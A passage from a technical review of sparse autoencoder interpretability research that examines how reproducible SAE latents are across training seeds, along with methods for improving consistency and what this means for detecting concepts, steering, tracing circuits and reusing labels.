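Because the anchors and the scoring targets are both class means, this result is weak evidence about which features CLIP uses. Thirty anchors are 3% of the classes, but the score lets several classes share one latent. If an anchor for one breed of dog has a cosine above 0.95 with the means of seven other breeds, that latent counts as recovering eight features. At that rate, 30 anchors would account for the full 24%. Counting how many class means lie that close to an anchor would show whether this explains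 the score. The main results also do not show whether anchoring changes the reconstruction error or the agreement between seeds.

### Penalising large weights

A cheaper change needs no known features. Jedryszek and Crook add the sum of all squared weights to the loss:

λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

Decoder directions have a fixed length of 1, so the penalty affects only the encoder. A latent that rarely fires gets little gradient from the reconstruction loss, so the penalty can shrink its encoder row to zero.

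On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live TopK latents that met the strict matching rule from under 2% to about 35%, and the share with a decoder match above 0.7 from under 10% to about 50%. But at k = 40, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of strictly shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a far smaller increase than the rise in their share. The baseline was also weak, since Lim and colleagues found far more matches on the same layer without any weight penalty.

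Jedryszek and Crook then tested steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the network's activations and checking whether the text changes as the latent's description implies. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% in the penalised SAE. However, the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from that SAE because they had no valid description. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%, which is 1.7 percentage points above 6.3%, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

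They suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. An ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this, but they have not trained one. Even if they are right, the penalty could be a convenient way to choose a width.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing how the loss measures error. The usual loss treats every direction of the residual r equally. They used

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r,

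where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and I is the identity. Setting α to 0 gives the usual loss, and raising it gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. This reduced the unstable share, as we would expect if unstable latents vary between runs because the usual loss barely depends on them. It also lowered explained variance substantially.

### Putting the latents in order

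Matryoshka SAEs make a latent's position matter, but latents within one level remain interchangeable. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give every latent its own level. Their loss is

p₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + p₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + pₘ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the active latents among the first j, and the weights p are positive. A consistent order is not valuable in itself, because matching already removes differences in order. The method is useful only if it also makes the directions more consistent.

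Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, under the spark condition and with an unrestricted encoder, the best dictionary is the true one, with features in order of frequency. A small example contradicts this. Suppose each input contains one of two perpendicular features, the first on 60% of inputs at strength 1 and the second on 40% at strength 2. If latent 1 represents the more common feature, the first term of the loss has an average error of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If latent 1 represents the stronger feature, the error is 0.6. Neither order leaves any error once both latents are available, so the loss favours putting the rarer feature first. Correlated features cause a further problem because the first few latents form a very narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries tend to mix correlated features within a single latent, which is called hedging.

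The method did well on synthetic data with 100 features, ranging from common to rare, in 80 dimensions. Five features were active on each input.

| SAE type | Match with true features | Match between runs | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.479 | 0.572 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed levels | 0.502 | 0.538 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random levels | 0.480 | 0.531 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.814 | 0.664 | 0.007 |

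The low reconstruction error surprised Wang and colleagues, because a more restricted SAE should not reconstruct better than a less restricted one. The other SAEs had probably trained badly. A second test used 32 features in 16 dimensions. Ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all matched the true features at about 0.9 when the features were nearly equally common.

On language models, ordered SAEs make only the early latents more reproducible. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, matched latents appeared in a similar order across runs, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. Their directions agreed better across runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs with random levels over the first thousand or so latents, but less well over the whole dictionary. On Pythia-70M, the advantage ended at about latent 128. Ordered SAEs also reconstructed slightly worse, and Wang and colleagues did not test them on practical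 tasks.

Agreement between dictionaries can be misleading. Ordered SAEs that shared a seed but trained on different text had almost identical orders and a mean matched cosine of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later latents had barely moved from their shared starting directions, which would explain why they agree.

### Making the sparse description unique

Nelson and colleagues change the SAE to better meet the conditions of their uniqueness theorem, chiefly low error and little overlap between active latents. The theorem also requires the strengths of any set of active latents to vary freely enough. They tightened this condition after translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and finding the original too weak.

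They make three changes to TopK:

1. **Signed latents:** keep the k activations with the largest absolute values, so that one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. This removes the need for pairs of opposite latents.
2. **An overlap penalty:** take the 2k latents that respond most strongly to an input, add up the squared cosines between every latent and each of the others, and divide by 2k. The result is zero when they are all perpendicular.
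3. **A five-step encoder:** correct the activations repeatedly instead of computing them in one pass.

The table covers SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, and each row adds one change to the row above. The fourth column gives the share of latents active in either run that were active in both. The last column scores how well removing latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.

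| Version | Squared error | Matched cosine | Active in both runs | Cue removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 40% | 0.381 |
| Signed latents | 0.177 | 0.873 | 63% | 0.330 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 53% | 0.348 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 38% | 0.293 |

Signed latents account for all the improvement in agreement, but they slightly increase error. They are also harder to interpret, because one latent may represent two opposite concepts, and setting it to zero no longer simply means that a concept is absent. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this explains the lower scores for cue removal. Accuracy at predicting labelled concepts stayed between 0.906 and 0.909.

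On synthetic data, the full method reached a matched cosine of 0.999 between runs, compared with 0.606 for TopK. But the true features in that data could take either sign, so an ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents per feature, and the one tested had only one. Signed latents alone raised the cosine to 0.935, so much of the gain came from giving the SAE the same form as the data. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that agreement between runs on real activations means the SAE has recovered the network's own features.

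*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) reports better results from replacing the encoder altogether. Its method, ConSDL, searches for the best sparse activations separately for each input. It recovered the dictionary and activations almost perfectly in 16 synthetic settings. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for dictionaries and 35.9% higher for activations than the average of six SAE types. That average may include some weak SAEs, so these figures do not show ConSDL's lead over the best one. They do suggest that better inference need not reduce agreement on real activations, even though the five-step encoder did reduce it.

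### Combining several runs

An early method, mutual feature regularisation, trains several SAEs in parallel and penalises them for learning different directions. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the rationale is that features found by several SAEs are more likely to reflect the structure of the data. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained two SAEs with the correct width and k on data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with 36 features active on each input. The test needs known features because a strong enough penalty would make the two SAEs agree on any dictionary.

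Another option is to train several SAEs separately and use all their latents. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) combined eight SAEs in two ways. Bagging trains them independently from different starting weights, while boosting trains each new SAE on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. Bagging gave more stable dictionaries, and boosting did better on every other measure of the dictionaries themselves. With boosting, the stability score ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across three language models, and explained variance was at least 96%.

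Bagging can increase agreement without improving any single run. A latent that appears in 25% of runs has a 90% chance of appearing in at least one of eight, so two pools of eight runs share many latents even if two single dictionaries do not. Bagging eight runs takes eight times as much training and produces a dictionary with many near-duplicate latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided these copies when they initialized dictionaries from their most reproducible pooled latents. Before selecting these latents, they discarded any whose cosine similarity with one already kept was 0.7 or more, and they limited further training to about 2 million tokens. The resulting dictionaries had a much smaller share of unstable latents at almost the same explained variance, and a modest number of source runs was enough. Results on practical tasks were mixed.

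| Test | Ordinary TopK | Built from recurring latents |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a label from one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Removing one concept without disturbing others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that when several runs are available, dictionaries can be made more stable without worsening reconstruction. However, the final training used only 2 million tokens, or about 240 updates at their usual batch size of 8,192, and even this made some latents less reproducible. Longer training on the ordinary objective might reduce reproducibility further.

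It may be possible to find the stable latents without the compute needed to train many runs. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to predict stability from six statistics of a single run, and it ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time. A classifier fitted to one seed's dictionary worked almost as well on another's.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook describe a method that uses several training runs in sequence. Each round scores latents by their effect on the language model's predictions and passes the highest-scoring ones to the next round with their encoder directions frozen. Of about 65,000 latents, 197 persisted. Their persistence is weaker evidence of reproducibility than recurrence in independent runs, because each round starts with the frozen directions instead of learning them again.

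### When runs agree on a wrong dictionary

Low agreement between two runs can show that at least one failed to recover the true features. Suppose recovery means that a dictionary has exactly one latent for each true feature, and that each latent has a cosine of at least 0.95 with its feature. Each latent is then within 18.2° of its feature, so matching latents from two successful runs are at most 36.4° apart and have a cosine of at least 0.80. A PW-MCC below 0.80 therefore means that at least one run did not meet this standard. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a "bare minimum" requirement for this reason.

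High agreement between training runs does not show that the dictionaries have recovered the true features. In Wang and colleagues' first synthetic test, TopK dictionaries scored 0.57 for similarity to each other but only 0.48 for similarity to the true features. If the errors in different runs were independent, the dictionaries would resemble the true features more than they resembled each other, so the runs must have shared some errors. Song and colleagues' proposal to treat PW-MCC as a lower bound on recovery therefore fails here.

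A constraint can itself cause errors that all runs share. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the colour and shape dictionaries have the same loss, but starting every run near the shape directions would make all the runs agree perfectly on shapes. They could agree in the same way even if the shape dictionary had the higher loss.

Agreement between ordinary runs carries some information about the network. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable features collapsed across a wide range of matching thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the features did not reveal this difference. The same control would usefully test the methods above. If archetypal SAEs built on one set of cluster centres agreed just as well on a random network, their agreement would come from the constraint or the shared starting point rather than from anything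 the network had learned.

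## What an interpreter can rely on

A latent can work well for one purpose and badly for another. Detecting a concept depends on the encoder row, which determines when the latent fires, while steering the network depends on the decoder direction. Absorption changes only the general latent's encoder row, so the latent misses cases but its decoder direction is still correct. Hedging tilts both the encoder row and the decoder direction, so it affects both detection and steering.

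### Detecting a concept

Absorption makes general latents miss cases, as with the word "short" in Gemma. Peng and colleagues found a similar gap in a Google embedding model, which turns each text into one vector. In each dictionary, they picked the latent that best detected inputs starting with "a" and measured its recall (the share of those inputs it detected) for several two-letter beginnings.

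| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |

The wider dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each latent's decoder direction contained part of the direction for "a". Detection of "a" improved again in much wider dictionaries. The dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the small dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, so it was probably caused by an L0 that was too low.

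A latent's description may not show what the latent misses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examined a Gemma Scope latent described as "mentions of living rooms". Its AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. Guessing gives 0.5. The latent did not fire on the French phrase for "living room". Another latent may detect that phrase, or the dictionary may have no latent for it.

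Kantamneni and colleagues also compared linear probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained directly on the activations, using 113 yes-or-no tasks. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents that best separated the two classes. They then selected the method with the best validation score for each task, with and without the SAE probes among the options. An SAE probe was selected on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes did not help when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse on altered inputs such as translations.

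An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations, so it cannot add information about a concept. It could only make the information already there easier for a small probe to learn. Width made little difference to the performance of SAE probes, but a higher L0 improved it, which fits the evidence that the L0 of many public SAEs is too low.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the labels more directly by checking whether a latent detects the concept in its own description. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The table also includes its steering scores, which range from 0 to 2.

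| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Using labelled examples to choose the latent closed about 90% of the gap between the SAE and the probe. The dictionaries therefore usually contained a good detector, but the descriptions often identified a different latent. The test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

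### Steering and removing a concept

If a latent's decoder direction mixes features, steering with it adds the unwanted features in proportion to the steering strength. In the earlier hedging example, the parent latent's direction was (0.96, 0.29), so steering with it at strength 10 adds 2.9 units of the child feature. Mixing that is harmless at ordinary activations could therefore matter when steering is strong.

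For steering, Wu and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. SAEs did far worse than prompting. Although the probe detected concepts very well, it steered worst of the methods in the table. These scores do not show how much of the SAEs' weakness comes from mixed directions, because poor labels also affect steering.

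Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute the poor steering that Wu and colleagues reported in *AxBench* to how the latents were chosen and labelled. They matched Gemma Scope latents to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On several forums, these latents steered nearly as well as LoRA (finetuning that trains few parameters) had in *AxBench*, but less well than prompting. Randomly chosen latents with their existing descriptions did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

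This is good evidence that some latents steer much better than the *AxBench* average. The comparison with LoRA is weaker, because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts. Prompting did better with the new tags than with the old descriptions, so LoRA might have improved too. The latents' scores also come only from the best matches, so they may be far from typical.

Setting a general latent to zero to remove a concept leaves the concept in any specific latents that have absorbed it. If the concept has split into several latents, the interpreter has to find and remove all of them.

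### Tracing circuits

A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out one computation in a network. Researchers often trace circuits through the latents of transcoders. Absorption can make these circuits misleading even within one training run. A circuit traced on "short" would lack the "starts with S" latent that appears for other S words, although the network may process all these words the same way.

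The units can also change between runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder cosine similarities across the pair both exceeded 0.7. A transcoder with a million latents had only about 22,000 shared ones, close to the paper's count of 20,480 neurons in the original network. For most training setups, more than half of the shared latents matched individual neurons, so an interpreter could have found much of what the transcoders reliably learned by examining the neurons directly.

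A whole circuit is less likely to reappear in another run than any one of its latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, the average latent had a probability of about 0.75 of reappearing in another run. If latents reappeared independently, all the latents in a ten-latent circuit would reappear together only about 6% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because circuits tend to include latents with large effects, and stable latents have larger effects on average. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of whole circuits between seeds. Such a comparison should also test whether a group of latents in one run has the same function as a different group in another, since unstable latents often occupy similar subspaces.

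### Reusing labels

Song and colleagues point out that researchers have to describe latents again for every new dictionary unless the same latents recur. But a description concerns when a latent fires, so a matching decoder direction is not enough to transfer it to a latent in another dictionary. In Peng and colleagues' 4,096-latent dictionary for the Google model, 73% of latents had a similar direction in every larger dictionary, but only 60% had a similar pattern of activations.

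Copying descriptions between matched latents also copies any mistakes in them. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Giving the same description to its match in another run would mislabel that latent too, even if the match were perfect.

### Claiming that a concept is absent

Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model so that they could check, for example, that it will never lie. Paulo and Belrose note that this assumes there is a single objective decomposition that an SAE can find. If each run misses some interpretable latents, we can infer little about the network from a latent's absence in one dictionary.

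Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a learned dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on synthetic data with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, using the correct L0 of 20 (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). When the features ranged from common to rare, TopK recovered 43% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%. All four recovered mainly the most common features, yet they explained about 71% of the variance.

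Training with more seeds helps if chance determines whether a run learns the concept. Five runs give at least a 95% chance of finding a latent that appears in half of all runs. Reaching the same chance takes 11 runs for a latent that appears in a quarter of runs, and 59 for one that appears in a twentieth. More seeds will not help if every run merges the concept into another latent or has no room for it.

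A linear probe can show that the activations contain a concept even when no latent matches it. But it needs labelled examples, so it cannot find concepts that nobody has thought of. A failed probe does not prove that the network lacks the concept, because the network may represent it nonlinearly or in another layer.

### Why a good explanation is not enough

Automatic explanations can score well even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. To score a description, they marked tokens in a passage and asked the language model whether the marks showed where the latent fires.

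In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were often similar. The gap was wider in the smallest models, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

The descriptions of the random networks' latents could still be accurate. A random network preserves some information about which token it received, so an SAE can learn latents that fire on one particular word. Such a latent is easy to describe, but the description doesn't capture anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent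 more abstract concepts. In random networks, the activations stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens.

Agreement between seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. In the random GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues used as a control, the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed, but descriptions of latents could still score highly. This is strong evidence that explanation scores and stability measure different things. However, it comes from one small model, and a drop in the overall share does not identify which latents reflect something learned.

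Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In some SAEs they froze the decoder directions or the encoder rows at random values. In others they trained the decoder directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The constrained SAEs had summary scores close to those of ordinary SAEs.

| Test | Constrained SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
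|---|---|---|
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labelled concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the network's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds would reveal a fully frozen decoder, whose directions stay random. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest match to a direction from another run would have a cosine of only about 0.1. The standard tests barely penalise random directions, so passing those tests is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

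### What dictionaries are for

Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space and don't claim that it is complete or unique. In their view, researchers are looking for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which they can then divide further. This view works best when researchers can test the hypotheses they draw from a dictionary without relying on that dictionary.

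*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) describes several such uses. For example, a researcher who wants to know which concepts predict clicks on news headlines can get candidates from an SAE and test each one on new headlines. If an SAE trained with another seed yields different candidates, the first set may have been incomplete, but the candidates that passed the test remain valid. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the poor results on detection and steering concern concepts the researcher already knows, for which probes and prompts are natural tools.

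Those poor results have affected laboratories' priorities. Peng, Movva and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority. But work on large dictionaries continued in 2026, including work on the JumpReLU dictionaries for the Qwen3 models.

Usefulness is a weaker defence when the claim is about the units the network uses. Song and colleagues argue that such claims require consistency, because another group cannot replicate a circuit that depends on one run's starting weights. They add that steering, unlearning and bias removal assume well-defined latents. Their argument is especially strong for dictionaries trained on private data, because outsiders cannot check the descriptions against the data, and recurrence between runs is one of the few checks available.

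Consistency makes more sense as a requirement for individual claims than for whole dictionaries. A researcher can rely on GPT-2's stable latents to recur across training runs, even though about half of the dictionary is less reproducible. Someone who uses a latent only to detect legal citations needs labelled text more than a second run. Consistency alone doesn't show that a latent matches a feature of the network, because different runs can produce the same wrong dictionary.

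A more ambitious goal is to find canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. Peng and colleagues give the strongest recent argument that such units exist. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a list of M, that the features' directions keep sparse combinations distinguishable, and that the data cover these combinations richly enough. They prove that no dictionary whose directions meet the same condition can describe all the activations with fewer than K active directions per input. If such a dictionary has fewer than M directions in total, it must use at least 2K of them for some inputs.

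In one example, a person sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" saves space, but describing a tree elsewhere then requires a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" describe both scenes at least as efficiently overall.

Peng and colleagues also prove that large enough dictionaries can detect both parent and child features. This seems to contradict the finding that the objective favours absorption, but the two results rest on different assumptions. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, every active latent adds to the loss, and the parent and child have equal strength. Peng and colleagues allow enough active latents for both features and let the child be stronger than the parent. The absorbing parent latent would then sometimes need a negative activation, which SAEs do not allow. Whether absorption is optimal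 may therefore depend on how tightly the objective limits active latents and how strong the child features are.

The experiments support some of the theory's predictions. On hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species, average detection at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In a 4,096-latent dictionary, one latent fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, while the largest dictionary had separate latents for them.

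Leask and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from tests in which small dictionaries lacked information and latents in large ones divided into parts. Peng and colleagues can reply that the small dictionaries had not yet separated their mixtures. But they use the latents of their largest dictionary as proxies for indivisible features, so their examples show that mixtures separate as width grows, not that the process ends. They also tested only embedding models, and the million-latent transcoder gained few stable latents from its width. Canonical units may exist, but nobody has yet identified a complete set in a language model.

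### Checks and their costs

| Check | Main cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Train several seeds | One full training run per seed | Whether all the runs share an error |
| Report how often each latent recurs | Many runs for a precise estimate | Whether the network uses the latent |
| Compare latents with a linear probe | Labelled examples | Whether there are concepts that nobody labelled |
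| Repeat the analysis on a random network | At least one more SAE | Which individual latents are sound |
| Ablate or steer with a latent | Extra runs of the network | Whether other latents carry the same concept |

Training SAEs with a few different seeds is practical for a model of moderate size. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for each SAE, so five seeds would take about two and a half days. But five runs give only a rough estimate of how likely an individual latent is to reappear. Even if a latent has a match in all four other runs, that probability could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it is at least 95% would take matches in all of 59 other runs. Small studies should therefore report the count itself, such as four out of four, instead of calling the latent stable.

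Training data for a probe can cost less than a cent per concept. Wu and colleagues used 144 training examples per concept and paid less than $0.00006 for each one they generated. Generated text may be easier to classify than real text, so a small set of real examples is also worth collecting. This set should include cases that the description covers but its author may not have considered, such as other languages. The "living rooms" latent looked almost perfect until Kantamneni and colleagues tested it in French.
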